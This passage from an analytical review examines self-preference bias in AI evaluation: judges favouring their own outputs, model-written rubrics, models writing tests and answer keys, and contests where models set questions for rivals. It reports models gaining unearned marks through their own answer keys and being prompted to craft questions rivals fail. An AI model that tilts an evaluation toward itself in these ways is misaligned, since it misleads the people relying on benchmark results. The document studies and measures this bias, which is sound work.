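| Global health | 2.1 | 1.1 to 4.1 |
| Complex responses | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Negative criteria | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |

Negative criteria describe faults, such as being overly verbose, so a judge favours an answer by failing to notice the fault. Their effect is small. The results don't clearly show that subjective criteria are more vulnerable to the bias. HealthBench also labels each criterion by the quality it measures, and criteria about communication quality were no more vulnerable than criteria about accuracy, though the interval for communication is so wide that the estimate of 6.5 means little.

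### A panel of five

Replacing the single judge with a majority vote of five models, one from each family, reduced the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20.15 to 4.18. The ratio fell from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 1.34 to 0.48 for Llama 4 Maverick. None of the changes on IFEval was significant.

The remaining 4.18 isn't necessarily self-preference. GPT-5 had one vote in five, so the panel could pass one of its failures only if at least two models from other families also passed it. Their votes are further evidence that GPT-5's mistakes were hard to spot. The five judges also tended to pass the same failed tests, and voting can't remove errors that most of the panel shares.

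### Who writes the checklist?

Even a neutral judge can produce a lopsided result if the criteria suit one contestant. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), three human graders, all graduates or students of Korean literature and language, scored six student essays and 24 essays by four models on a 16-criterion rubric they had helped to develop. The models' essays scored 18.35 points higher on average, out of 100. They received full marks for spelling in all 72 ratings and for register in 70. The students came first or tied for first on creativity and natural phrasing, but the graders agreed less on those criteria. Six essays are too few to compare students with models in general, but giving more weight to spelling would clearly help the models, and giving more to creativity would help the students.

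When models write the criteria, they tend to choose the same broad qualities as people but miss the specific requirements. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) asked five models to write criteria for tasks such as summaries and dialogue. When the models were given only a description of the task, between 67% and 92% of a model's distinct criteria matched a criterion written by people, such as coherence or fluency. *RubricRAG* (2026) gave models the harder task of writing criteria for individual HealthBench questions and found that they captured some of the general intent but not the clinical detail.

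In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had chosen a winner, favouring pairs where the worse answer looked better because it was longer, neater or more confident. Each judge chose a winner with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with a rubric written by human experts who hadn't seen the answers.

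| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the models' own rubrics were of little use on these deliberately difficult pairs. In a comparison of five ways of generating rubrics, 54% to 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) also concludes that checklists don't always improve evaluation. A survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), cites a case where carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% to 42.9%.

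Two of Zhang and colleagues' examples suggest that model-written criteria can reward models' bad habits. One user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric rewarded asking for the rate. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so it passed an answer that assumed 3% and failed one that asked for the rate. Another user wanted code to convert every possible database query from one format to another. The human-written rubric required the answer to admit that this was impossible, while the model-written rubric required particular software libraries. A contestant that tends to guess instead of asking would do well under both model-written rubrics.

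These problems may not last. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), GPT-5.4's own rubrics still gave only 60.3% on the same benchmark, but a new method of producing rubrics brought an open model within 0.3 points of the result it got with human-written rubrics. Rubrics that are better on average could still favour the model that wrote them, and none of these studies checked which models' answers benefited.

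### When one contestant wrote the criteria

This has happened on a public benchmark. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, tested AI agents that search the web and write long reports. Human experts wrote the 100 tasks, and the researchers chose four qualities to assess, such as depth and readability. Gemini 2.5 Pro then set the weights of those qualities for each task, wrote the detailed criteria and judged the reports. It compared each one with a reference report, which came from Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent:

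score = 100 × (report's marks) / (report's marks + reference's marks)

Google's agent came first with 48.88, and OpenAI's came second with 46.98. A report scores 50 if it gets the same marks as the reference, and more if it gets better marks. The reference was an earlier report by Google's agent, so we would expect that agent to score near 50 even with a fair judge. Wang and colleagues call the result a pervasive bias towards Gemini and note that it scored over 97% of the maximum, which they wrongly take to be 50.

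The second-place score is more informative. If we apply the formula to the averages, Google's agent earned about 96% of the reference's marks and OpenAI's about 89%. We can't tell whether OpenAI's agent deserved the lower figure. Du and colleagues had experts score four agents' reports on 50 of the tasks, and the experts' scores correlated strongly with Gemini's. But because the agents differed so much in quality, the correlation could easily be strong even if Gemini scored one of them slightly too high, and that could be enough to decide first place.

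According to *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), the benchmark has since replaced its Gemini judge with GPT-5.5 but kept the criteria, weights and reference reports that Gemini made. Gemini no longer gives the verdicts, but it still influences what counts as a good report.

### What a direct test would need

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a contestant gains from writing the checklist. The closest is in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge of image preferences and changed only the model that wrote the rubric. The judge agreed with people 79.2% of the time using its own rubric, 78.3% using GPT-5's and 77.5% using a small Qwen model's. The choice of rubric writer made a modest difference to accuracy, but the models that wrote the rubrics weren't contestants.

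A direct test would have several models each write a checklist for the same questions, without seeing any answers, and then answer the questions themselves. A judge unrelated to any of them would mark every answer against every checklist. Some checklists are stricter than others, so the researchers would calculate how far each contestant scored above the average contestant on the same checklist:

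author's advantage = (lead on its own checklist) − (average lead on the other models' checklists)

Suppose a model scores 80 on its own checklist, where the average contestant scores 70, and 66 on the other contestants' checklists, where the average is 60. It leads the average by ten points on its own checklist and by six on the others, so writing the checklist added four points to its lead. The test should also include checklists written by human experts. If the model leads by ten points on those as well, its checklist may simply have been better than its rivals'.

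Much of the necessary data may already exist. *GenRubric* (2026) has 700 questions with expert-written rubrics and answers from eight models. Four of those models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5) also wrote rubrics. *GenRubric* measures how closely each model's rubrics reproduce the experts' ranking of the answers, but the same data could show whether each of the four ranked higher under its own rubric.

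## What happens when one contestant writes the test?

A contestant can write the questions, not just the checklist. Developers increasingly have models write questions because existing tests soon become too easy for the contestants and people are slow to write new ones.

The designer usually gives the model a prompt that describes the subject and specifies a topic, style and length, which are often picked at random from long lists so that the questions vary. The model writes a question to match. It may also write the correct answer, and sometimes it scores the contestants' answers. A contestant that does these jobs might benefit by writing questions that happen to suit it, putting its own mistakes in the answer key, or scoring its own answers too generously.

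A model has an *own-question advantage* if it does better on questions it wrote than its results on other questions predict. A high score on its own questions doesn't prove this, since those questions may be easy for all the models.

### A translation test

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), Wenda Xu, Agrawal and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each create a translation test. The main tests covered translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. Models have seen relatively little text in these languages, so their translations still differ in quality. Each model wrote 200 texts per language, and all three models translated them. The model that wrote a test then scored every translation, including its own, from 1 to 6.

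Some tests are harder than others and some judges are stricter, so the researchers converted the scores for each text into ranks, with 1 as the best, and averaged them. A model's bias is

bias = (average rank on its own test) − (mean of its average ranks on the other two tests)

A negative number means that the model ranks itself higher than its peers rank it.

| Who wrote and scored the test | Gemini's average rank | GPT's average rank | Claude's average rank |
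|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.222 | 1.525 | 1.564 |
| GPT | 1.509 | 1.222 | 1.782 |
| Claude | 1.457 | 1.506 | 1.123 |

Gemini's bias, for example, is 1.222 − (1.509 + 1.457)/2 = −0.261, or about a quarter of a place. GPT's is −0.294 and Claude's is −0.550.

Each of the three models came first on the test it wrote. If we leave out each model's score on its own test, the results give a consistent order of Gemini, then GPT, then Claude. Gemini therefore probably deserved its first place, while GPT moved up from second and Claude from third. The researchers describe all three results as self-bias overriding the order that the peers agree on, but that is true only of GPT and Claude.

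### Writing the texts or scoring the translations?

To separate the two jobs, the researchers replaced the models as scorer with MetricX-QE, a program trained to rate translations. They also had the models score translations of human-written texts.

| The model's job | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Scoring the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
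| Both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, but only Claude's figures fit that conclusion. Their evidence is that every model favoured itself more when it did both jobs than when it only wrote the texts. However, Gemini and GPT favoured themselves most when they only scored, so writing the texts as well didn't add to their bias. The averages for the three rows are −0.15, −0.35 and −0.37, which suggests that most of the bias came from scoring. This comparison is rough, because the human-written texts were different texts.

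Google made both MetricX-QE and Gemini, but that probably doesn't matter here. Any bias toward Gemini's translations would affect all three tests, so the subtraction would remove it.

### When the peers are biased too

The formula treats the peers' rankings as correct, although the peers are contestants that favour themselves. When a peer moves itself up, it pushes its rivals down, which makes their self-preference look larger than it is. If there are no ties and each of the three models lifts itself by 0.10 places on its own test, each rival drops by 0.05 places and the formula gives a bias of −0.15 for everyone. The average of −0.15 for writing alone could therefore reflect a real gain of about 0.10 places.

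Ties make the problem worse. Without ties, the ranks on each test would add up to 6. In the table of ranks they add up to between 4.1 and 4.5, so ties must be common, with tied translations sharing the better rank. Suppose three translations are equally good and only Claude is biased. Gemini's and GPT's tests rank all three translations first, while Claude's test ranks Claude first and the other two second. Claude's measured bias is then 1 − 1 = 0, while Gemini's and GPT's are both 1 − (1 + 2)/2 = −0.5, so the formula wrongly identifies Gemini and GPT as the biased models.

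A better baseline for any two models is the test written by the third. Gemini ranked 0.049 places ahead of GPT on Claude's test and 0.303 places ahead on Gemini's own test, a gain of 0.254 places. Across all pairs, the average gain is 0.16 places for Gemini, 0.43 for GPT and 0.51 for Claude. All three still favour themselves, but GPT now looks nearly as biased as Claude, whereas the original formula put it close to Gemini. The third model may have preferences that help one of the pair, and no human rankings of these translations are available to check that.

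### Avoided topics and narrow style

Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's own texts might suit it. The first is that a model avoids writing what it can't translate. In the main experiment, each model had to supply a reference translation with every text, so a model that lacks Bemba medical vocabulary, for instance, might write about the weather instead.

To test this, the researchers compared these texts with texts that the models wrote without a reference translation. Gemini's Bemba texts had a MetricX-QE error score (lower is better) of 8.49 without references and 2.73 with them. The change was much smaller for GPT (5.33 to 4.76) and Claude (4.07 to 3.89). So Gemini, at least, wrote texts that were easier to translate when it had to translate them itself. But easier texts help their author only if they are easier for it than for its rivals, and dropping the references didn't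 reduce the bias. In Bemba, the three models' average bias was −0.47 with references and −0.51 without.

The second reason is that a model with a weak grasp of a language writes in a few narrow patterns, which it may handle better than its rivals do. The researchers measured how many short sequences of letters each text shared with its five closest matches from each model. For all three models, a text resembled the same model's other texts more than it resembled the rivals' texts, even though the prompts specified different topics and styles.

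Some texts were so narrow that they became repetitive. In 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT's, the same four-word sequence appeared at least ten times. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeats the word *lurawinak* dozens of times. Gemini translated the whole run as "various other activities", with no sign of the repetition.

This example can't explain much of the bias. The published percentages imply that Gemini cleaned up the repetition in 12 of its own 89 broken texts, while GPT did so in eight of them and Claude in five. GPT had no advantage on its own 23 broken texts. Claude wrote no broken texts, yet it had the largest bias when it both wrote and scored.

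### Filtering for variety

If narrow style causes the bias, more varied texts should reduce it. Xu and colleagues tested this by choosing 50 of each model's 200 texts in three ways, again scoring with MetricX-QE. These figures are averages for Bemba and Aymara.

| Texts kept | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 most similar to the model's other texts | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| 50 at random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
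| 50 least similar | −0.170 | −0.195 | +0.045 |

This is the best evidence for the narrow-style explanation, because the researchers changed the variety of the texts and the bias changed with it. The practical benefit is smaller than it looks in the table. An organiser who doesn't filter gets something like the random texts, and compared with those, filtering reduced the average bias from −0.17 to −0.11. When the models also scored the translations, the bias fell only from −0.40 to −0.37. Filtering also requires a model to write four times as many texts as the test will use.

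### Languages in which the models are fluent

The bias mostly disappeared when the models wrote their texts in English and then translated them into Bemba or Aymara. No model's bias exceeded 0.15 places in either direction, and in four of the six cases the model ranked itself slightly lower than its peers did. The researchers attribute this to the models' varied English, which contains fewer patterns that only the model that wrote the text handles well.

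However, the direction of translation also mattered when people had written the texts and the models only scored. The bias was −0.30 for Gemini, −0.44 for GPT and −0.30 for Claude when translating into English, but −0.11, +0.05 and +0.10 when translating out of it. The models' writing style can't explain that difference, but shared errors might, since a model is more likely to misread a Bemba sentence than an English one, both when translating and when scoring.

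The researchers also tested open-ended chat by having each model write prompts in the style of Chatbot Arena and score all three models' replies. The average bias was −0.07 in English and −0.06 in Korean, compared with −0.26 in Bemba. But GPT's bias was about −0.21 in all three languages, so greater fluency in a language doesn't reduce every model's bias.

When the same three models wrote and scored Bemba tests for three open models (Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Large and Qwen3-32B), all three test writers ranked the open models in the same order. None of the test writers was competing, and the open models differed clearly in quality.

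### When the author also writes the answer key

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, studied multiple-choice tests in which one model writes both the questions and the answer key, and a program does the marking. They used a human-made benchmark as the baseline instead of the opinions of peers. Because tests differ in difficulty, they first divided a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models:

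relative score = (model's accuracy) / (reference models' average accuracy)

bias = (relative score on its own test) − (relative score on the human-made test)

Suppose a model scores 80% on the test it wrote, where the reference models average 64%, and 69% on the human-made test, where they average 60%. Its scores relative to those averages are 1.25 and 1.15, and its bias is the difference, 0.10. On a test where the average is 60%, that equals six percentage points. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an average bias of 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding.

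The researchers then looked for the source of the bias by letting the model control one part of the test at a time.

| What the model controlled | Maths | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording of questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Everything | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The first three rows add up to more than the fourth, so the effects overlap, but the answer key clearly matters most. If a model believes a runny egg takes ten minutes, it will put "ten minutes" in the key and give the same answer as a contestant. It gains a mark it didn't earn, and every rival that answers "six minutes" loses one. OpenAI's o3-mini checked the models' maths keys and judged about 12% of them wrong. In an earlier paper by the same team, *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025), a manual check of 80 generated questions found three with the wrong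 answer marked and three with no correct option.

Yuan and colleagues also prove that models agree with their own keys more than with other models' keys, on average. Let *p*ᵢ(*y*) be the probability that model *i* gives answer *y*, and let *T* be the number of models. Then

(average agreement with own key) − (average agreement with a randomly chosen model's key) = (1 / 2*T*²) × Σ (*p*ᵢ(*y*) − *p*ⱼ(*y*))²

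where the sum covers every pair of models *i* and *j* and every answer *y*. A sum of squares can't be negative, and this one is zero only if all the models answer alike. For example, if model A answers "six minutes" 80% of the time and "ten minutes" otherwise, it matches its own key 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. If model B answers "six minutes" 40% of the time, A matches B's key only 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44% of the time. The proof is about the average, so an individual model can still do better on someone else's key.

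### Silencer's corrections

Silencer corrects each source of bias separately. The models pool their lists of topics and other attributes before writing, to broaden the choice of questions. A randomly chosen model rewrites each question to vary the wording. The model that originally wrote the question sees every model's answer and reasoning, then decides on the correct answer again to improve the answer key.

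The last step combines all the models' tests into one. A test gets more weight if its results correlate strongly with the combined results. The program recalculates the combined results with the new weights and repeats the process until the weights stabilise. The table shows the effect of each step in maths.

| Version of the test | Self-bias | Correlation with the human-made test |
|---|---|---|
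| Original | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| Pooled topics only | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| Rewritten questions only | 0.107 | 0.80 |
| Rechecked keys only | 0.111 | 0.83 |
| All three corrections | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| All three, tests combined equally | 0.022 | 0.92 |
| All three, tests combined by weight | 0.014 | 0.94 |

Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, the average bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the average correlation with human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The extra steps increased the cost by about 30%.

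Most of the improvement came from combining the tests. If wrong answer keys cause most of the bias, rechecking them should have helped a lot, but it raised their accuracy only from 87.7% to 89.2%. Combining the tests works mainly by diluting each model's advantage. If seven models contribute equally, each writes a seventh of the questions, so its advantage on those questions counts for about a seventh as much. A newcomer that wrote none of the questions is therefore still at a slight disadvantage against the seven that did.

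The weighting assumes that the combined results are close to the truth. If most test authors share a bias, their tests will agree with one another and get more weight, while a fairer test that disagrees with them gets less. With only three authors, the weighting barely reduced the bias, from 0.031 to 0.030.

Contestants may have seen the questions in human-made benchmarks during training. A contaminated model does unusually well on the human-made test, so its bias on its own test looks too small. Its high score also raises the reference average, which makes the other models' bias look too large. Yuan and colleagues found signs of contamination in two of the seven models in maths and four in language understanding. But they identified contamination by looking for models that did better on the human-made test than their results on model-written tests predicted, so bias in the model-written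 tests could distort this check too.

### Newer models

No one seems to have repeated the translation experiment with newer models, but several teams that used models to write benchmarks have checked whether those models had an advantage on them. For *SemVerBench*, Chen and Liu (2026) had Claude, GPT and Gemini models each write 60 questions about whether a version of a software package meets a stated requirement, such as "at least 2.0 but below 3". They discarded the models' suggested answers and used two independent programs to produce the answer key. Six models then took the test.

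GPT-4.1 scored 10 points higher on the GPT questions than on those by Claude and Gemini. This was the largest advantage, but it was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14 points lower on its own questions, and that difference was significant. The simplest explanation is that Gemini wrote the hardest questions, which would lower its score on its own questions and make the other models appear to have an advantage on theirs.

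Averaging over the three families cancels out these differences in difficulty, because each family's questions count equally as its own and as part of the others' baseline. The average gap was +2.9 points for the Claude models, +7.7 for the GPT models and −13.9 for Gemini, for an overall average of −1.1. That suggests no general advantage for models on their own family's questions, although with so few questions the overall average could be off by several points.

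*BenchBench* (Yandan Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) had models from eight families write computer science questions with answers, and removed questions with faulty keys. The same calculation, a family's score on its own questions minus its score on other families' questions, gives results from +2.6 points for GPT to −9.1 for Claude, with an average of −0.6. Contestants as a whole scored about three points lower on Claude's questions than on the rest, which explains only a third of Claude's deficit.

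Coding tests give similar results. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) used tasks written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 to test nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Contestants had only a small, non-significant advantage on tasks written by older models from their own family, after adjusting for the contestant, the task writer's family, the programming language and the kind of task. The contestants also ranked in nearly the same order on each writer's tasks, with correlations of at least 0.91. The researchers had run the code and had people review every task, which would have removed many faulty answer keys.

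Two earlier coding benchmarks took precautions against the bias. In *UniCode* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 solved 61.6% of its own problems and 56.6% of those by OpenAI's o4-mini, and the researchers then pooled problems from five authors. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) used DeepSeek models to write and check its tasks, and a small DeepSeek model to filter out easy ones. The researchers hoped the filter would offset any advantage for DeepSeek models, but it hurt a small Qwen model more, so this kind of offset can penalise a model that had no part in writing the test.

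Von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBaxBuilder*, avoided using biased peers as the baseline. They built one version of a secure programming test with GPT-5 and three other models, and a second version with four different models, led by Gemini 3 Pro. They then used six models that had helped with neither version to fit a line that predicts a contestant's score on one version from its score on the other, which adjusts for difficulty. Models with an advantage on the version they helped write would score higher on it than the line predicts, and neither group did so systematically.

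Six models are few for fitting such a line, and all six (GPT-4o, two Claude models, two Qwen models and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were relatives of models that had helped to build one of the versions. If a model writes questions that also suit its relatives, the line will include some of the advantage it was supposed to reveal.

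## What happens when every contestant sets questions for the others?

In 1535 Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, a Venetian mathematician, to a contest. Each man deposited thirty problems with a notary, and whoever solved more of the other's problems within fifty days would win. Tartaglia solved all thirty of Fior's, and Fior solved none of Tartaglia's. *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) and *The Token Games* (Henniger and Poesia, 2026) each cite this contest as the inspiration for one between language models. Henniger and Poesia add that Tartaglia's win revealed he had found a general method for cubic equations before anyone had published one.

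Neither man could gain a point by solving his own problems. Both also set the same number of problems, so any benefit from setting them was open to both, unlike in a test that one contestant writes for everyone.

Three other recent contests use the same idea. *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) had six models write short programs and predict what each other's programs would print. *Environment Duels* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had nine models write small text games for one another. *League of LLMs* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) had eight models set, answer and judge questions in mathematics and programming. Their rules differ, which affects how much a setter can gain.

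| Contest | What the setter is rewarded for | Who checks the answers | Do a model's own questions count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKATE | Questions that rivals fail, according to the prompt, though only answers affect the ranking | A program | Yes |
| MathDuels | Hard problems, which make up half the final rating | The setter's answer key, corrected by GPT-5.4 where solvers disagree with it | No |
| Environment Duels | Hard games and useful hints, ranked separately | The game's own code | Yes |
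| The Token Games | Puzzles that the setter can answer and the opponent can't | A program | No, but the setter loses a point if its own solution is wrong |
| League of LLMs | Nothing | The other models, using the setter's reference answer | No |

### Questions that rivals fail

A game of SKATE lasts 50 rounds. In each round every model writes a short Python program, and all six models, including the one that wrote it, try to pick the program's output from four options. Running the program gives the right answer. The model that wrote it supplies nine wrong options, and three of them, chosen at random, appear each time the question is asked. Gould and colleagues repeat each question until they have a stable estimate of how often each model gets it right. A model can't enter a question that closely resembles one it has already set.

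The prompt offers one point for a valid question and one for each correct answer. It also tells the model that the way to win is to write questions its competitors can't answer, as long as it expects to predict the output itself at least 55% of the time. Because of these instructions, the experiment can't show whether models would favour themselves without being told to.

Some models misjudged what they could answer. At first, Claude Haiku 3, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash set questions that they failed themselves, while GPT-4o and two Claude Sonnet models set questions that were too easy for them. Gould and colleagues therefore looked separately at the questions that each model had written and answered correctly more than 55% of the time. Within this group, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Haiku 3 and Sonnet 4 did best on their own questions, and Sonnet 3.5 came close. None of Haiku 3.5's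 questions met the threshold. The researchers conclude that models can write questions that favour themselves.

The filter could produce this result even if no model had tailored its questions. Suppose each model has an independent 50% chance of understanding any program, including its own, and answers correctly only if it understands the program. An author that writes 50 questions will answer about 25 of them correctly. The filter keeps those 25, on which the author scores 100% and its rivals still score about 50%. On the full set of 50, every model scores about 50%. The author's 50-point lead comes entirely from discarding the questions it got wrong while keeping questions its rivals got wrong.

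The effect is smaller if models are unsure about every question instead of knowing some and not others. If each model picks the right option half the time on every question, only luck can push an author's estimate above 55%. It takes about 100 attempts to reach the precision that SKATE requires, so the author's apparent lead on the remaining questions would be about eight points. At least some of the real questions are closer to the case where models either know the answer or don't, since on one of them two models scored 100% and the other four scored 5%.

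To test for tailoring, the researchers could apply the same filter to a model that didn't write the questions. For example, they could keep only the GPT-4o questions that Gemini answers more than 55% of the time. Gemini's lead over the other models on those questions would show how large a lead the filter produces by itself. If models consistently had larger leads than this on questions they wrote, writing the questions would probably be giving them an advantage. Gould and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

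A contestant could also apply the filter itself, by submitting only questions it can answer. In a six-model contest that counts each model's answers to its own questions, a model that would otherwise score 50% could then get 100% on a sixth of the questions, which would raise its overall score to 58%. Its rivals could do the same, and if they all succeeded, no model would move up the ranking.

The ranking of six models hardly changed when Gould and colleagues let the two stronger models set questions too. The four weaker models wrote all the questions for the first ranking, and Sonnet 3.5 and later Sonnet 4 then joined them. If those two models had a large advantage on their own questions, they should have pulled further ahead.

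### Sitting out your own problems

MathDuels follows the 1535 rules more closely, because entrants don't attempt their own problems. Each of the 19 entrants, some of which were the same model at high and low reasoning effort, wrote 30 problems across six areas of mathematics, for a total of 570. An entrant first wrote itself a prompt for creating a hard problem, then wrote a problem and its answer, and finally made the problem harder. The other 18 entrants tried to solve it.

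Under this rule, models don't answer their own questions, so they can't get marks for repeating mistakes in their own answer keys. Yuan and colleagues found that such marks were the main source of own-question advantage. Models still make these mistakes. For example, Kimi K2.5 gave 199 as the answer to a counting problem it set, but 16 solvers found the correct answer, 98.

Excusing authors from their own problems creates a different issue, because an author of hard problems gets an easier test than its rivals. On average, solvers got 62.9% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's problems right, the lowest rate for any author. Suppose a rival solves 90% of everyone else's problems and 63% of Gemini's. It would score about 88.5% overall, whereas Gemini would score 90% if it were equally good.

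Xu and colleagues correct for this with the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing that estimates the solvers' abilities and the problems' difficulties together:

probability of solving = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s* − *d*))

Here *s* is the solver's ability and *d* is the problem's difficulty. The solver has a 50% chance of success when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. The researchers find the values that best fit all 10,062 attempts, then convert them to a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of success. Because the formula accounts for difficulty, skipping its own hard problems shouldn't raise an author's rating as a solver. But the formula assumes that a problem is equally hard for all solvers of the same ability, so it can't detect a problem that happens to suit one of them.

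Each model also gets a separate rating as an author, based on the average difficulty of its problems. If a model answers its own problem incorrectly, its credit for that problem is capped at its average for the ones it answered correctly. GPT-5.4 was the best solver, with 2268 to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2214, but Gemini was the best author, with 1624 to GPT-5.4's 1473. Gemini therefore won overall by 1919 to 1870, though that result depends on weighting the two ratings equally.

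Xu and colleagues describe solving and authoring as partly separate skills. The correlation between the two rankings, calculated from the published ratings, is about 0.6. But Grok 4.20 was the seventh-best solver and the worst author, while Gemini 3 Flash at low effort was the worst solver and the eighth-best author.

Technical problems weren't always the hardest. GPT-5.2 wrote a topology problem that involved a lot of advanced theory, and 17 entrants solved it. Only 11 solved its two-sentence problem asking how many ways there are to colour the corners of a 12-sided polygon under certain rules. The solver has to find a method for the colouring problem, while anyone who knows topology can see how to approach the other. Most authors found it difficult to write problems that strong models couldn't solve, and every solver got about 39% of the valid problems right.

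### A contestant that checks the answers

MathDuels uses GPT-5.4, which is also a contestant, as its verifier. If any solver's answer differs from the author's, GPT-5.4 receives the problem, all the answers and the solvers' reasoning. It then decides whether the problem has a single well-defined answer and, if so, which answer is correct. It excluded 11 of the 570 problems.

To check whether the choice of verifier mattered, Xu and colleagues repeated the process on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of GPT-5.4. The two verifiers agreed on whether to exclude a problem 97.5% of the time. This is weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter, because exclusions are so rare that a verifier that never excluded anything would have agreed with GPT-5.4 on 98% of the 570 problems. The two verifiers also disagreed on about ten problems, nearly as many as GPT-5.4 excluded in the whole contest.

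The verifiers' agreement on the answers is better evidence. Among the problems both kept, they chose the same answer 99.4% of the time and differed on two. The researchers checked those two by hand and found that each verifier had been wrong once.

A few biased decisions about which problems to exclude probably wouldn't have changed who won. If GPT-5.4 had kept a flawed problem of its own that was 600 points more difficult than the average of its other problems, its author rating would have risen by 20 points and its overall rating by 10. It finished 49 points behind Gemini, so it would have needed about five such decisions to catch up.

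### Games with hints

Environment Duels tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks that take many steps. Each of the nine models wrote ten text games. In one, the player must find the fault in a cooling system before the coolant runs out. The player has 24 actions to win in each game. The model that writes a game also writes a hint, and tries to make a game that capable models lose without the hint and win with it.

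All nine models, including the one that wrote the game, play four versions of each game, with and without the author's hint. The author then sees examples of how the others played and can revise its game and hint once. Only the revised games count towards the scores.

Each model's solve rate covers 90 games, including 10 of its own. Jin and colleagues don't report the own-question advantage, but other researchers should be able to calculate it from the released attempts.

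The design limits how much a model can improve its ranking by doing well on its own games. After the revisions, models won an average of 78.5% of games without the hint. If a model with that average won all its own games, it would gain 21.5 points on a ninth of the total, or 2.4 points overall. Its difficulty score would also fall, because that score includes the model's attempts at its own games.

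### Why the best solvers weren't the best authors

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the two best solvers, but neither ranked above fourth for difficulty or seventh for useful hints. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B took the top three places in both rankings, with one tie. As solvers, they ranked third, seventh and fourth respectively.

Jin and colleagues suggest that training explains this. DeepSeek's developers report using agents to create practice tasks and adjust their difficulty, which is close to what contestants do when they set questions. The explanation is plausible, but Jin and colleagues didn't compare versions of a model with and without such training.

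The researchers also suggest that the best solvers learned less from the feedback because the examples they saw came from weaker players. GPT-5.6 Sol left its games essentially unchanged, while Qwen's revisions lowered the win rate on its games by 13.1 points. But across all nine models, the correlation between solving skill and the change in win rate was only 0.10, so skill explains little of the variation.

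Faulty games may account for some of the difficulty. All nine models lost three of the 360 game versions when playing without the hint. These three were judged invalid by Claude Opus 5, by GPT-5.6 Sol and in a manual review. Qwen wrote one of them, which hid the delivery deadlines until after the player had made the deliveries. Gemini wrote the other two, in which the stated temperature rule didn't match the code. The researchers removed all three, but they audited only versions that every model had lost. If a few models won a game despite a similar flaw, it would have stayed in and made its author look better at setting hard tasks.

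Each author's difficulty score also comes from just ten games, so one or two unusual games could shift its rank.

### Hints for models of similar strength

An author's hints can also help some contestants more than others. Jin and colleagues grouped the models by how well they solved games and looked at games they had won without a hint. When the weakest solvers replayed those games with a hint from one of the strongest models, they lost 17.7% of the time, compared with at most 7.7% with hints from other authors. The strongest solvers lost at most 3.1% of their replays, whichever group wrote the hint.

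This is probably because strong models left more for the solver to work out. Weaker models tended to name the trap and the right move, while the strongest explained the underlying rule. For a runny egg, a weaker model might write "take it out after six minutes", while one of the strongest might write "the yolk sets at about 70 degrees", which helps only a solver that can work out the time from the temperature. Weak solvers given hints of the second kind committed themselves early and lost after a median of 13 actions. They had won the same games in about 20 actions by exploring slowly.

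Some of these losses may have nothing to do with the hint. A weak solver that wins a game once might lose the next attempt anyway, particularly if it barely won the first time. The researchers could measure this by having the models play twice without a hint.

The pattern also doesn't mean that a model's own hints help it most. Qwen's hints raised its win rate by 10 points on its own games, while GPT-5.6 Sol's hints raised Qwen's win rate by 17.5 points on GPT's games. Each figure comes from about 40 pairs of attempts, so the difference is only three games.

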